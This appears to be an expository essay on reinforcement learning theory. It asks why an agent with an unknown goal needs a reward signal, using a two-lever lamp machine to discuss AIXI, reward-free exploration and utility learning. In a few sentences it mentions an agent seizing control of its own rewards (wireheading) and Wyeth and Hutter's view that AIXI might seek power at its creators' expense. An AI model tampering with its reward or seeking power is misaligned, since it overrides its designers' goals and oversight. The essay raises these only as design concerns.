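# Why an agent needs a reward signal when its utility function is unknown, and how reward differs from other inputs

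## The agent, its inputs and its goal

Reinforcement learning is the branch of artificial intelligence that studies systems that learn to act from a reward, a number that scores their actions after they take them. The agent is the system that chooses the actions, and its environment is everything it acts on and receives signals from. Examples of agents include a chess program and a robot that picks up litter.

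A designer who knows the goal in advance and can write it down can build it into the agent. Often the designer can't do this, so the agent has to get its goal later, while it trains or runs, usually through a reward signal. In *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2006) described an agent, an environment and the signals between them, noted that this setup still had no goal, and added a reward channel so that one agent could serve many goals.

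### The loop

The agent and the environment take turns. The agent sends an action, and the environment returns a percept, which is everything the agent receives at that step. A percept contains an observation and, in some designs, a reward.

*Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Sutton and Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning, describes a robot that collects empty soda cans in an office. At each step the robot observes whether its battery is high or low. It can search for cans, wait for someone to bring one, or, when the battery is low, recharge. Each can earns a reward of 1. If the battery runs flat, somebody has to rescue the robot, and the reward is −3.

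Sutton and Barto draw the line between agent and environment at the limit of what the agent can change at will. A robot's motors and sensors therefore belong to the environment, even though they are part of its body, and so does whatever computes the reward. The line doesn't depend on what the agent knows. An agent can know how its rewards are computed without directly controlling them, just as a person can understand exactly how a Rubik's cube works and still fail to solve it.

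### A machine with two levers

An agent operates a machine with two levers and two lamps. The left lever lights the green lamp with probability 0.9 and the red lamp otherwise. The right lever does the reverse. An episode is ten pulls. The agent's designer wants one of the two colours to light as often as possible, but nobody has told the agent which. The designer is equally likely to want green or red, and the choice stays the same for all ten pulls.

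The agent knows all of the machine's probabilities before the first pull, so it learns nothing about the levers from the lamps. It lacks only knowledge of its goal. Most real agents start out ignorant of both their surroundings and their goal, which makes it hard to say what they have learned from a given reward.

A *history* is the sequence of actions and percepts so far. After two pulls, it might be left, green, left, red. In symbols, a history of t steps is a₁e₁a₂e₂…aₜeₜ, where a stands for an action and e for a percept. The action comes first because the lever machine shows nothing until someone pulls a lever. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) uses the same order. Majeed (2021), in *Abstractions of General Reinforcement Learning*, starts with a percept instead, reasoning that a real system usually has some initial condition for the agent to react to, but he regards the two orders as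 logically equivalent.

A *policy* is a rule that gives the next action, or the probability of each action, for every possible history. "Pull left until a red lamp lights, then pull right for the rest" and "toss a fair coin before every pull" are both policies. The rule's input is the whole history because early events can matter later. Much of the textbook theory avoids using the whole history by assuming that the current state already contains everything relevant about the past. The agent needs no memory to predict the lamps, since each pull is independent of the one before. But if a reward arrived after the first pull, it would be evidence about the colour the designer wants, and it would still be evidence at the tenth pull.

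A *predictive model* is a probability distribution over future percepts, given the history and the agent's future actions. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes the one-step case, where the model gives the probability of each possible next percept, given the history and the action the agent has just taken. For example, the lever agent's model gives green a probability of 0.9 after a left pull, whatever the history.

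A *utility function* gives each possible history or outcome a number that measures how good it is. If the designer wants green, the utility of an episode is the number of green lamps in it, and if the designer wants red, it is the number of red ones. An agent that does not know its goal does not know which of these two functions applies. A utility function need not be a count or a sum. One could give 1 to every episode that ends on a green lamp and 0 to all the others. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, define utility on whole histories. They generalise AIXI, a mathematical idealisation of an agent that maximises reward, so that the sum of rewards is only one of the utility functions the agent might have.

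The *reward signal* is the number, delivered at a step, that the agent is designed or trained to increase. If the designer wants green and the third pull lights the green lamp, the 1 that arrives is the reward signal at step three. The *reward function* is the rule that determines this number, here 1 for green and 0 for red.

An *episode* is one run of the task from start to end, such as the ten pulls in this example or a game of chess. The *return* is the sum of the rewards over an episode. If the rule gives a reward of 1 for each green lamp and 0 otherwise, and six of the ten lamps are green, the return is 6.

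Some designs give later rewards less weight, usually by shrinking the weight by a constant factor at each step. How quickly the weights shrink can determine which of two agents counts as better. Legg and Hutter illustrate this with an environment that gives a reward of 1 when the agent chooses action 1 and 0 when it chooses action 0. One agent always chooses at random. Another chooses 0 for a hundred steps, then 1 until step 5,000, and then chooses at random. The random agent does better on average over the first hundred steps, but the other does better over a few thousand. In the limit, both receive the same average reward per step. The lever machine example has only ten pulls, so it ignores discounting and counts every pull equally.

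The timing of the rewards matters there. The machine might give an *in-episode reward* of 1 or 0 after each pull, while the agent can still act in the same episode. Or it might give a *terminal reward* after the tenth pull, equal to the number of lamps of the wanted colour. If there are six such lamps, the return is 6 either way.

### The goal, the rule and the number

People use the word "reward" for the goal the designer has in mind, for the rule meant to express that goal, and for the number that reaches the agent. The rule may fail to capture the goal, and the agent may receive a different number from the one the rule gives.

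A designer who wants the green lamp to light might write a rule that gives a reward of 1 for every left pull, because the left lever nearly always lights green. This rule differs from the goal, since it also rewards a left pull that lights the red lamp. While the machine works as described, the mistake does no harm, because pulling left is the best way to get green. But if somebody swaps the two bulbs, the rule still rewards left pulls, even though nine in ten of them now light the red lamp. Sutton and Barto warn against the same mistake in chess. They say the designer should reward a program for winning and not for capturing pieces, since a program rewarded for captures may find ways to capture pieces while losing the game.

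The reward can also be wrong when the reward function matches the goal. Suppose the designer writes the correct rule, 1 for green and 0 for red, but attaches it to a light sensor that occasionally misses a flash. The agent will then sometimes get a 0 when it should have gotten a 1.

The literature uses these terms inconsistently. Holtman (2021), in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, notes that many texts define both a reward function and a reward signal. Some treat the two as identical, while others treat the signal as limited, perhaps even distorted, information about a "true reward function" that represents what people really want from the agent. Under the definitions above, that "true reward function" is the designer's utility function, and "reward function" means the rule that actually produces the numbers, whether that rule is good or bad.

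An agent can receive rewards without knowing the rule that determines them. The *Reinforcement Learning Problem* section of the AI textbook *Foundations of Computational Agents* describes a small game in which the agent collects prizes, can suffer damage, and can repair the damage by visiting a certain square. At first, the agent knows only that there are 250 states and four actions. At each step, it also learns its current state and the reward it has just received. It has no concept of damage, so the repair square seems useless until the agent has landed there by chance, while seeking prizes, often enough to learn the square's value from its rewards. The lever agent has a much easier task because it already knows that the rule rewards one of two colours and only has to learn which one.

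Legg and Hutter point out that reward for a particular agent is an interpretation of what has happened, not a property of the universe itself. Something has to do the interpreting, and they argue that it cannot be the agent, because an agent in full control of its own rewards could give itself the maximum forever. They think the most accurate picture would have a separate goal system that reads the state of the environment and rewards the agent accordingly, though for convenience they treat that system as part of the environment. On the lever machine, the goal system would be a small box that reads the lamps and outputs a 1 or a 0. The levers and lamps would work the same without it.

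### Reward inside the percept or beside it

Some authors make reward part of the percept. Legg and Hutter, for example, describe an environment with four possible percepts: (cold, 0.0), (warm, 1.0), (hot, 0.3) and (roasting, 0.0). The first entry in each pair is the observation and the second is the reward. *A Model-Free Universal AI* follows the same convention and defines the percept space as the set of all pairs of an observation and a reward. On the lever machine, one such percept would be (green, 1).

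Others send the reward through a separate channel. In Sutton and Barto's diagram of the loop, one arrow from the environment to the agent carries the new state and another carries the reward. The lever agent would then receive "green" through one channel and the reward "1" through the other.

Majeed uses both forms and calls the first "reward embedding". He says they are formally equivalent under mild assumptions, so one can move a reward function from outside the loop into the environment without changing the problem. The assumptions are mostly technical. For instance, if percepts include rewards, the set of possible rewards must be countable, as it is when every reward is 0 or 1.

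This equivalence concerns how to describe the problem, not what a particular agent does with the number. Suppose two agents both receive the percept (green, 1). The first picks the action that leads to the highest expected sum of second entries. The second only predicts the next percept, so it treats the 1 as one more thing to predict. Sending the number on a separate line would not change this, because the second agent could predict it there too.

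Wyeth and Hutter define a percept as an observation and "(possibly)" a reward, and they leave the choice of utility function open. An agent whose utility function is the sum of rewards pursues reward. If its utility function were instead the number of green lamps, it could receive the same percepts, but the 1s in them would not affect how it ranks histories.

### Three claims

The argument for giving an agent a reward signal when its goal is unknown depends on three claims, and the lever machine is simple enough to test them all.

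1. Prediction does not choose. The lever agent knows precisely how each lever behaves, and the claim is that this knowledge gives it no reason to pull one lever over the other.

2. Terminal and in-episode rewards do different work. They can add up to the same return, but a payment after the first pull leaves nine pulls on which the agent can use it, and a payment after the tenth leaves none. This holds even if one accepts the reward hypothesis, the proposal that any goal amounts to maximising the expected sum of some reward signal.

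3. Reward must be wired in as reward. A 1 that arrives after a green lamp steers the agent towards green only if the agent's design, or the procedure that trains it, already treats that number as something to increase. Otherwise it is one more observation.

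## Testing what a predictive model leaves undecided

We can test whether an agent's predictions determine what it should do by changing its goal while keeping its predictive model fixed. If the best action changes, the model alone is not enough to determine it.

On the lever machine, if the designer wants green, a left pull yields an average of 0.9 lamps of the wanted colour and a right pull 0.1. If the designer wants red, the two values swap. The best lever therefore changes from left to right, even though the machine and the model are the same in both cases.

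When the lever agent doesn't know which colour is wanted, a left pull is worth ½ × 0.9 + ½ × 0.1 = 0.5, and so is a right pull. As long as it learns nothing about the colour, it lights an average of five lamps of the wanted colour per episode under any policy.

Better prediction doesn't break the tie. Suppose a mechanic fixes the machine so that left always lights green and right always lights red. The agent can now predict every lamp with certainty, and a left pull is worth ½ × 1 + ½ × 0, which is still 0.5. More generally, let p be the probability that the designer wants green and q the probability that a lever lights its usual colour. A left pull is then worth

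pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) = ½ + 2(p − ½)(q − ½).

When p is ½, the last term is zero whatever q is. It is also zero when q is ½, because the levers then give no control over the lamps and knowing the goal is useless. Otherwise the two kinds of knowledge multiply, so a good model makes information about the goal more valuable but can't replace it. For example, if the agent is 60% sure that the designer wants green, a left pull is worth 0.58 on the ordinary machine and 0.6 on the repaired one.

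Sometimes an agent can rule out an action without knowing its exact goal. If we add a third lever that lights nothing, it is worth 0 whether the designer wants green or red, so the agent should never pull it. To conclude this, the agent needs to know not only what its model predicts but also that the designer wants some lamp to light. If the designer might prefer darkness, the third lever could be the best choice.

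### A goal for every policy

With no restriction on the goal, a model rules out nothing at all. The proof is short. Take any deterministic policy, meaning one that fixes a single next action for every history. Call a history consistent with the policy if every action in it is the one the policy gives at that point. Then define a utility function U that gives 1 to consistent histories and 0 to all others:

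U(a₁e₁…aₙeₙ) = 1 if aₜ = π(a₁e₁…aₜ₋₁eₜ₋₁) for every t from 1 to n, and 0 otherwise,

where π is the policy. An agent that follows π always produces a consistent history, whatever percepts it receives, because consistency depends only on its own actions. Its expected utility is therefore 1 under every predictive model. No policy can do better, since U never exceeds 1. So π is optimal.

Of the 16 possible histories of two pulls, four are consistent with the policy "pull left until a red lamp lights, then pull right for the rest": left, green, left, green; left, green, left, red; left, red, right, green; and left, red, right, red. Anyone who follows the policy will get one of these four, even if somebody swaps the bulbs.

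AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* describes a version of this argument in which even a creature that only twitches is maximising some utility function. The argument also covers policies that choose actions at random, though less interestingly, because a utility function that assigns every history the same value makes every policy optimal.

U restates the policy as a goal, and no designer wants "left until red, then right" for its own sake. The proof therefore has no bearing on which goals are plausible. But rejecting U as silly requires an opinion about goals that the predictive model does not contain.

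### Goals that depend only on observations

Most designers care about what happens, not which lever the agent pulled. Suppose, then, that utility may depend only on the lamps. The proof no longer works because utility can't depend on the agent's actions. The model now starts to matter.

If we replace the dead third lever with one that lights green half the time and red the other half, the new lever's value lies exactly midway between the values of left and right for any goal that concerns only the lamps. It ties with them if the agent doesn't care which lamp lights, but it is never strictly best. The model is therefore enough to show that an agent with such a goal never needs the new lever, but choosing between left and right still requires a preference between green and red.

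The restriction also affects how many goals favour an action. Suppose the levers are reliable and the agent decides, before three pulls, whether to cut the machine's power. It can produce eight sequences of lamps with the power on, but only "dark, dark, dark" with the power off. If we draw a utility for each of these nine sequences independently at random from the same range, cutting the power is best with probability 1/9. If utility may also depend on the pulls, the probability rises to ½, because the agent can pull the dead levers in eight different ways, which gives eight possible histories with the power off and eight with it on.

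Counting goals this way gives some idea of what an agent with an unknown goal might do, but it assumes that utilities are random, and designers do not pick goals at random. It also does not help the lever agent choose a colour.

### Exploring before the goal arrives

A model is still worth having early because it lets an agent do most of its learning before anyone sets the task. Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues (2020), in *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, split the work into two phases. In the exploration phase, the agent runs a number of episodes and records the states it sees and the actions it takes, but gets no reward. In the planning phase, it receives a reward function, possibly one chosen to make the task as hard as possible, and must compute a good policy from its record without interacting with the environment again.

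Jin and colleagues proved that the exploration phase needs a number of episodes of order

H⁵S²A/ε²,

leaving out constants, logarithms and a term that matters less when ε is small. H is the number of steps in an episode, S the number of states and A the number of actions. Each reward lies between 0 and 1, and ε is how far the agent's expected return may fall short of the best possible. Doubling the number of states, or halving ε, multiplies the bound by four. Doubling the length of an episode multiplies it by 32.

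To explore, the agent makes up a separate reward for each state and each step of the episode: 1 for being in that state at that step and 0 otherwise. It runs an existing learning algorithm on each reward to find policies that reach the state. It then follows policies chosen at random from this collection, tries random actions when it reaches the target states, and uses the results to estimate the transition probabilities. Some states have only a tiny probability of being reached under any policy. The agent needs to know little about these, because they add almost nothing to any policy's expected return.

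With high probability, the same record then works for any number of reward functions. This is useful because designers often adjust a reward function by trial and error, and each new attempt could otherwise require new data.

An agent needs more episodes when it doesn't know the goal. If it has the reward function from the start, it needs on the order of SAH²/ε² episodes. Jin and colleagues proved that without the reward function, no method can guarantee success with fewer than order S²AH²/ε², which is S times as many. In *Reward-Free RL is No Harder Than Reward-Aware RL*, Wagenmaker, Chen and colleagues (2022) explain that the gap arises because an agent that knows where the reward is can study those regions closely and neglect the rest.

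They also found a class of problems where the gap closes, except for a factor that depends on H. In a linear Markov decision process, the transition probabilities and rewards are linear functions of d known features of the state and action. Exploring these problems without a reward takes on the order of d²H⁵/ε² episodes, while an agent that knows the reward needs on the order of d²H²/ε² in the worst case. The two bounds depend on d and ε in the same way.

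Long episodes are less of an obstacle than the H⁵ suggests. Zhang, Du and Ji (2020), in *Nearly Minimax Optimal Reward-free Reinforcement Learning*, reduced the requirement to about S²A/ε² episodes, with only a logarithmic dependence on H. The two bounds aren't directly comparable, because the paper caps the total reward at 1 and assumes that the transition probabilities stay the same throughout an episode.

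However efficient exploration becomes, someone still has to supply the reward function when planning starts. The lever agent has nothing to explore, so it already needs one. It will compute "always pull left" if the reward function assigns 1 to green, and "always pull right" if it assigns 1 to red.

### Behavioural foundation models

A behavioural foundation model is an agent that learns many behaviours before anyone gives it a task. Researchers have used such models to control simulated humanoids, among other things. During training, the agent learns to describe each state s by a list of numbers φ(s), its features. It describes each task by a task vector z, a list of the same length. The reward for a state under task z is φ(s)·z, the sum of the products of matching entries. Training draws task vectors at random and improves a policy for each, so the agent ends up with a policy for every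 z. It also learns how often each policy will visit each state.

To set a task, someone takes a sample of states, typically up to 10,000, and labels each with the reward it should earn. The simplest recipe multiplies each label by the features of its state and takes the average:

z = average of r(s)φ(s).

The agent then runs the policy for that z without further training.

If the lamps were the states, the features might be (1, 0) for green and (0, 1) for red. In a sample with equal numbers of each, labelling green 1 and red 0 gives the task vector (½, 0), and reversing the labels gives (0, ½). Labelling both 0 gives (0, 0), which assigns every state the same reward and so favours none of the learned policies, although the model still has them all.

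Most earlier work instead uses ordinary least squares, which picks the z whose rewards come closest to the labels overall. The two methods agree, up to scale, when the features are uncorrelated and equally large on average. Both can fail when the features can't express the reward function exactly. Tu, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *Task Inference Beyond Least Squares in Behavioral Foundation Models*, describe a typical failure, in which most states have low rewards and a few have high ones. Least squares fits the low-reward states well but can badly misestimate rewards in the high-reward ones.

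Their remedy starts from the least-squares answer and adjusts the task vector z to push the rewards of good and bad states further apart. It doesn't change the features, the policies or the predictions of future visits, so their experiments amount to the fixed-model test on trained agents. The new vectors usually helped across the benchmarks. In one maze, with a common type of features, changing only the task vector raised a simulated ant's success rate from 77.5% to 88.8%, but in another maze it lowered the rate from 51.5% to 45.7%.

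Tu and colleagues also prove a limit on how much return an agent loses by using a reconstructed reward. The loss is at most the largest error in that reward multiplied by the difference between the states the agent's policy visits and those the best policy visits. A wrong reward therefore causes no loss if it leads the agent to the same states as the right one. For example, the rule that rewards left pulls instead of green lamps causes no loss as long as the bulbs aren't swapped.

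An agent can also have the right task vector and the wrong model. *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (Grigsby, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tested behavioural foundation models on a grid where each cell has its own reward and the agent has to find the best cell and stay there. With a fixed layout, the models handled new reward functions. When training included several shuffled layouts, performance collapsed because the agent couldn't tell which layout it was in. A lever agent would have a similar problem if it knew the designer wanted green but thought there was an even chance that somebody had swapped the bulbs. In the formula above, q would be ½ and both levers would again be worth 0.5. Grigsby and colleagues recovered much of the lost performance by training the agent to estimate its surroundings from recent experience.

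Jeen (2024), in *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, produced both kinds of failure in one simulated walker by adding noise to its observations. The agent misidentified the task when only the component that infers the task received the noise, and misidentified its state when only the components that predict and act received it.

### Recovering the model from the policy

So far, we have derived a policy from a model and a goal. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) instead recover an agent's model from its policy and goals.

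The agent receives a goal and the history so far, and responds with an action. A goal can be a sequence of sub-goals, such as reaching one state and then another, or a choice between such sequences. A goal's depth is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence. For every goal of depth up to n, the agent must succeed with a probability of at least (1 − δ) times the best achievable probability, where δ is its failure rate.

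The method is to ask the agent either-or questions. One could offer the lever agent a choice of two goals for 100 pulls of the left lever: that at most k of them light green, or that more than k do. The agent's first move shows which goal it has chosen. A competent agent chooses the more likely one, so it picks "more than k" at k = 80 and "at most k" at k = 95. The switch comes at k = 90, so an observer can estimate that the lever lights green about 90% of the time without looking inside the agent or watching the lamps.

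If P is the true probability of a transition, the error in the estimate is at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

For a probability of 0.9, a perfect agent and goals of depth 101, the bound is about 0.04. It shrinks as the agent becomes more reliable or handles deeper goals. The agent can still know little about rare transitions, since it can do well on most goals without that knowledge.

The result doesn't hold for agents that pursue only the immediate outcome of their next action. Suppose the lever agent always pulls left when asked for green on the next pull. It would do this whether left lights green 90% of the time and right 10%, or left 60% and right 40%, so the probabilities can't be inferred from its policy. Richens and colleagues prove that the policy of such an agent gives no useful bound on its environment's transition probabilities.

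*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that randomise their choices and to environments the agent sees only in part. For randomising agents, the proof assumes a failure rate below one half. Cifuentes also shows that the agent needs to be good at far fewer goals than the original proof required.

These results show that anyone who builds an agent able to achieve many long goals has also built a predictor. Prediction and purpose are still different things, because the agent in the theorem takes its goal as an input that someone else provides. The model extracted from the agent would be the same whichever goal it received next.

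### Rats that learned a maze without food

Animals can also learn about their surroundings well before they have a use for the knowledge. In 1930, many psychologists thought that animals learn a maze because reward strengthens the correct turns. Tolman and Honzik tested this that year in *Introduction and Removal of Reward, and Maze Performance in Rats*. They ran hungry rats once a day through a maze with 14 junctions and counted the wrong turns.

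One group of rats found food at the end of the maze every day, and its errors fell steadily. A second group never found food in the maze and improved only a little. A third group found nothing for ten days and made about as many errors as the second. On the eleventh day, these rats found food at the end for the first time. On the twelfth, their errors dropped to about the level of the first group.

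One meal could hardly have taught the rats the way through 14 junctions. They must have learned much of the layout during the ten days when the maze held no food, and they began to use that knowledge when they had a reason to reach the end quickly. Psychologists call this latent learning.

The experiment may not show learning without any reward, because the experimenters took the rats out of the maze at the end of each run. The rats may have found this rewarding, which could explain why the unfed rats improved at all. Unlike the lever agent, the rats were also hungry and wanted food from the first day, so the meal on day eleven only had to show them where to find something they already valued. Latent learning is good evidence that animals can build a model before they use it, but much weaker evidence about how an agent acquires a goal.

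### Copying people

An agent can act without any reward by predicting what a person would do next and then doing that. Language models begin roughly this way, by learning to continue text that people wrote.

Suppose the lever agent has many records from operators who wanted green. It predicts that an operator would pull left, so it pulls left. If the records come from operators who wanted red, it pulls right. The machine and the training procedure are the same in both cases, so the agent's goal must come from the records, and whoever chose them also chose the goal, knowingly or not. Inverse reinforcement learning, which aims to work out explicitly what the operators wanted, is one of the ways of giving an agent a goal that the next section compares.

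Mixed records show more clearly what the agent is missing. If half the operators always pull left and half always pull right, the agent's first pull is equally likely to be left or right. If it pulls left, its history looks like that of a green-seeking operator, so it predicts left again and keeps pulling left for the rest of the episode, as if it had a definite goal. It lights an average of nine lamps of the wanted colour in half of its episodes and one in the other half. Its overall average is five, no better than chance.

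Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, treats predicting actions and predicting their consequences as two questions about a single probability distribution over actions and observations. A policy gives the likely next action, and a world model gives the likely next observation. This helps show how one network can do both jobs. But the policy in Zhu's definition depends on the task as well as the history, and Zhu assumes that somebody provides the task. The agent's design must also turn the prediction into an action, because a program could predict that an operator will probably pull a lever left and only print that prediction.

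### Curiosity

Curious agents seem to be a harder case. They explore in order to learn, and no one has to pay them for it.

Someone has to give an agent a motive to explore. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection*, points out that an agent with no motivations would have no motivation to do anything, including learn. In practice, designers usually supply the motive as a reward that the agent computes for itself. Jin and colleagues' agent explores by working through a long list of made-up rewards, one for each state and step. Grigsby and colleagues give their agent a bonus, with an adjustable weight, for reaching new states and for meeting transitions that it predicted badly.

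Different kinds of curiosity can also lead to different actions. Suppose the machine has two more levers. A noisy lever lights green or red with equal probability, and the agent knows this. A mystery lever always lights the same colour, but the agent doesn't know which. An agent that wants surprising observations will pull the noisy lever for ever, because each pull gives one bit of surprise on average, against about 0.47 bits for the original levers. An agent that wants to improve its model has nothing to learn from the noisy lever. It will pull the mystery lever once, after which it knows everything about the machine and has no reason to prefer any lever.

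The same difference arose when theorists designed knowledge-seeking agents, idealised agents whose only aim is to learn about their environment. Orseau introduced them in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* (2011), for environments without randomness. In a random environment, an agent of this design can get stuck observing noise. Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter avoided this in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments* (2013) by having the agent maximise the information it expects to gain about which environment it is in.

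The two curious agents on the lever machine have the same model but choose different levers. So by the test at the start of this section, curiosity is a goal, and a designer has to choose which version to install. The same is true of active inference, a theory in which an agent's preferences are predictions about what it will observe, because something has to supply those particular predictions. Curiosity is very useful for an agent that will get its real task later, but it doesn't help the lever agent find out which colour the designer wants.

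### Believing that something is good

The agent's beliefs might supply the goal. A model can cover people as well as levers, so an agent with a good enough model of its designer might come to believe that green is the right colour to light. It may then seem to need nothing more.

Yet two agents could agree about what the levers do, both be 90% sure that the designer wants green, and still behave differently. An agent designed to pursue the wanted colour pulls left, while one designed to pursue the unwanted colour pulls right.

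A defender of the idea could answer that the second agent believes only that the designer likes green, not that green is good, because anyone who truly believed green was good would want it. On this view, wanting something is the same as believing it to be good. The philosopher David Lewis argued against this view in "Desire as Belief" (1988) and simplified the argument in "Desire as Belief II" (1996). In its simplest form, the view is that how much a rational agent desires something equals the probability it gives to that thing's being good. Lewis showed that this equation can't keep holding as a rational agent learns in the ordinary way.

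The lever machine can illustrate the problem. Someone has pulled a lever chosen by a coin toss, and the agent hasn't seen the lamp. It gives probability ½ to the green lamp having lit and, independently, ½ to green being good, so there are four equally likely cases. A reliable witness then reports that the green lamp lit, green is good, or both. This rules out one case and leaves the other three with probability ⅓ each. Green is good in two of them, so the agent's belief that green is good rises to ⅔. According to the thesis, its desire for the green lamp to have lit must also be ⅔.

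The agent then learns that the green lamp did light. Two cases remain, and green is good in one of them, so the agent's belief that green is good falls to ½. Its desire should therefore fall to ½ too. But in the decision theory Lewis used, the desirability of an event is the average value of the cases in which it happens, weighted by their probabilities. Learning that the event happened removes only the other cases, so it does not change this average. The desire would have to both stay at ⅔ and fall to ½, which is impossible.

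Huw Price replied in "Defending Desire-as-Belief" (1989) that the thesis should use a conditional probability. The desire for green should equal the probability that green is good given that the green lamp lights. In the example, that probability is ½ both after the witness's report and after the agent learns about the lamp, so the contradiction disappears. Lewis accepted in 1996 that a conditional version is consistent, but argued that it works only if the value of every fully described possibility is fixed in advance and is the same for all rational agents. Then the agent's changing beliefs do not create its basic desires.

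Price's version comes close to describing the lever agent. That agent values a lamp at 1 if it is the wanted colour and 0 if it isn't, and its beliefs determine how likely each colour is to be the wanted one. If it became 90% sure that the designer wanted green, a left pull would be worth 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82 and a right pull 0.18, so it would pull left without ever having received a reward. A belief about what is good can therefore guide an agent's actions, provided that the agent is already designed to pursue whatever it believes to be good and has some source of evidence about what that is.

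## Choosing how the goal reaches the agent

The most direct option is to build the goal into the agent. A chess program, for example, can contain code that scores checkmate as a win. Legg and Hutter object that this limits each agent to one goal. If an agent is built to light the green lamp, a designer who turns out to want the red lamp lit can't use it.

People usually solve this problem by telling each other what they want. Legg and Hutter considered doing the same with agents, but decided that this assumed too much, since the agent would already have to understand the language. They note that explanation fails even with animals as intelligent as dogs and cats.

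Legg and Hutter therefore added a channel with "the simplest possible semantics", which carries a number indicating how good the agent's current situation is. The agent tries to collect as much of this reward as it can. They acknowledge that this is also a built-in goal in a narrow sense, but it leaves open what will cause the rewards. They compare it to training an animal that may only ever want treats but can be taught many different tricks with them.

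With this option, the designer must make the agent pursue the number, which is useful only if someone or something can recognise a good situation and send a high number when it occurs. In *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Hutter (2012) imagines a humanoid robot whose reward combines its battery level, the condition of its body and scores from human teachers. He thinks fairly crude teachers would be enough, provided they tend to give higher rewards for better behaviour.

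### The AIXI rule

AIXI, the idealised reward maximiser, shows exactly where the reward enters a decision. Hutter writes its rule in one line, which is easier to read in two parts:

aₖ = argmax[aₖ] Σ[oₖrₖ] … max[aₘ] Σ[oₘrₘ] (rₖ + … + rₘ) × W(o₁r₁…oₘrₘ | a₁…aₘ)

W(o₁r₁…oₘrₘ | a₁…aₘ) = the sum of 2^(−ℓ(q)) over all programs q for which T(q, a₁…aₘ) = o₁r₁…oₘrₘ

The current step is k and the last is m. Each percept contains an observation o and a reward r, and the square brackets show what each maximum or sum ranges over. T is a universal computer, which can run any program. Each program q is a complete hypothesis about the environment. Given the agent's actions, it outputs every observation and reward. Its length in bits is ℓ(q), so a program ten bits longer than another gets about a thousandth of the weight.

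AIXI considers each action it could take now, each percept that might follow, the best action after that, and so on to the last step. It adds up the remaining rewards in each possible future and weights this total by W, the combined weight of all the programs that fit the past and would produce that future. Then it takes the action with the highest weighted total.

AIXI learns by discarding programs that contradict its history. These programs output rewards as well as observations, so AIXI learns what earns reward the same way it learns everything else. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes AIXI as starting out highly uncertain about both the environment's dynamics and the reward function. On the lever machine, some programs output a 1 with the green lamp and others output a 1 with the red. After receiving the percept (green, 1), AIXI discards every program that outputs a 1 only with the red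 lamp.

AIXI predicts rewards and observations together, but the bracket (rₖ + … + rₘ) contains only rewards. Suppose one pull is left, and all the remaining programs give a reward of 1 for green and 0 for red. A left pull gives (green, 1) with probability 0.9 and (red, 0) with probability 0.1, so its value is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9. A right pull has a value of 0.1. Replacing the green bulb with a blue one while keeping the rewards the same would not change either value, but swapping the 1s and 0s would make AIXI switch levers.

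No computer can run AIXI exactly, but *Reinforcement Learning via AIXI Approximation* (Veness, Ng and colleagues, 2010) describes an agent that approximates it. Its predictor turns each percept into bits and predicts them one at a time. In noughts and crosses, 18 bits encode the observation and 3 encode the reward, and the predictor treats all 21 alike. Only the planner, which simulates possible futures, adds up the rewards.

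This agent needed about 500,000 steps to learn to play well against an opponent that moved at random. The main difficulty was learning to avoid illegal moves, which lost the game immediately. A person could have explained that rule in one sentence, so reward can be a slow way to convey a goal even when it works.

### A utility function over histories

In Wyeth and Hutter's generalisation of AIXI, a utility function u takes the place of the sum of rewards. For histories of a fixed length, the agent chooses the policy π that maximises

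Σ[h] P(h | π) u(h),

where P(h | π) is the predicted probability of history h if the agent follows π. Part of the motivation is safety. Wyeth and Hutter think that AIXI would arguably seek power in order to secure its rewards, even at its creators' expense, so they want agents whose goals a designer can set directly.

The designer then has to assign a number to every history, including strange ones. Some assignments leave the agent with no best policy. In one of Wyeth and Hutter's examples, an agent gets utility only the first time it takes a certain action, and the amount at step t is 1 − 1/t. Acting at step 2 gives ½ and acting at step 10 gives 0.9. Acting one step later always gives more, but never acting gives nothing.

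They exclude such cases by requiring the utility function to be continuous. Roughly, this means a long enough opening stretch of a history must determine its utility to any desired accuracy. The example violates this because an agent that has waited a million steps could still end up with a utility of 0 or almost 1.

The designer must also decide how to value a history that breaks off, since some of AIXI's programs stop producing percepts. Wyeth and Hutter describe an environment with a safe action that gives a reward of 1 and a risky action that gives a reward of 2 but has a ½ chance of ending the history before the reward arrives. The first reward has a weight of ½, the next ¼, and so on. Always choosing the safe action has a value of 1, while always choosing the risky one has a value of ⅔ if we treat the break as death and count nothing after it.

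Another suggestion is to treat the break as ignorance about what comes next and assume the worst continuation. In this environment, the worst possible reward is 1 per step, so the risky policy is worth 4/3 and beats the safe one. The designer's interpretation of missing percepts therefore determines which policy the agent chooses.

A more common problem is that the designer can't write the function. Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of making people happy. They define utility on states of the environment, which the agent has to represent internally. If the agent is a neural network, its designer may not be able to read those representations, let alone write a function that scores them. A function on histories avoids this because its inputs are ordinary actions and percepts, but then the designer has to specify what happiness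 looks like in camera pixels, for example.

A designer can fix an agent's utility function before choosing its goal. For example, the lever agent's utility function could count green lamps if the first percept is a green card and red lamps if it is a red card. The designer can then choose the colour after building the agent, because the function already specifies what each card means.

### Learning the utility function

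Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*, proposed a more general design called a value learner, an agent that maximises a utility function it doesn't initially know. It considers many candidate functions and weights each by its probability given the history. At each step, it takes the action that maximises

Σ[h] P(h | history so far, action) Σ[U] P(U | h) U(h).

The outer sum covers the complete histories h that might result, weighted by the agent's predictive model. The inner sum covers the candidate utility functions U. For each U, the agent multiplies the utility U assigns to h by the probability that U is the right function, given everything that happens in h.

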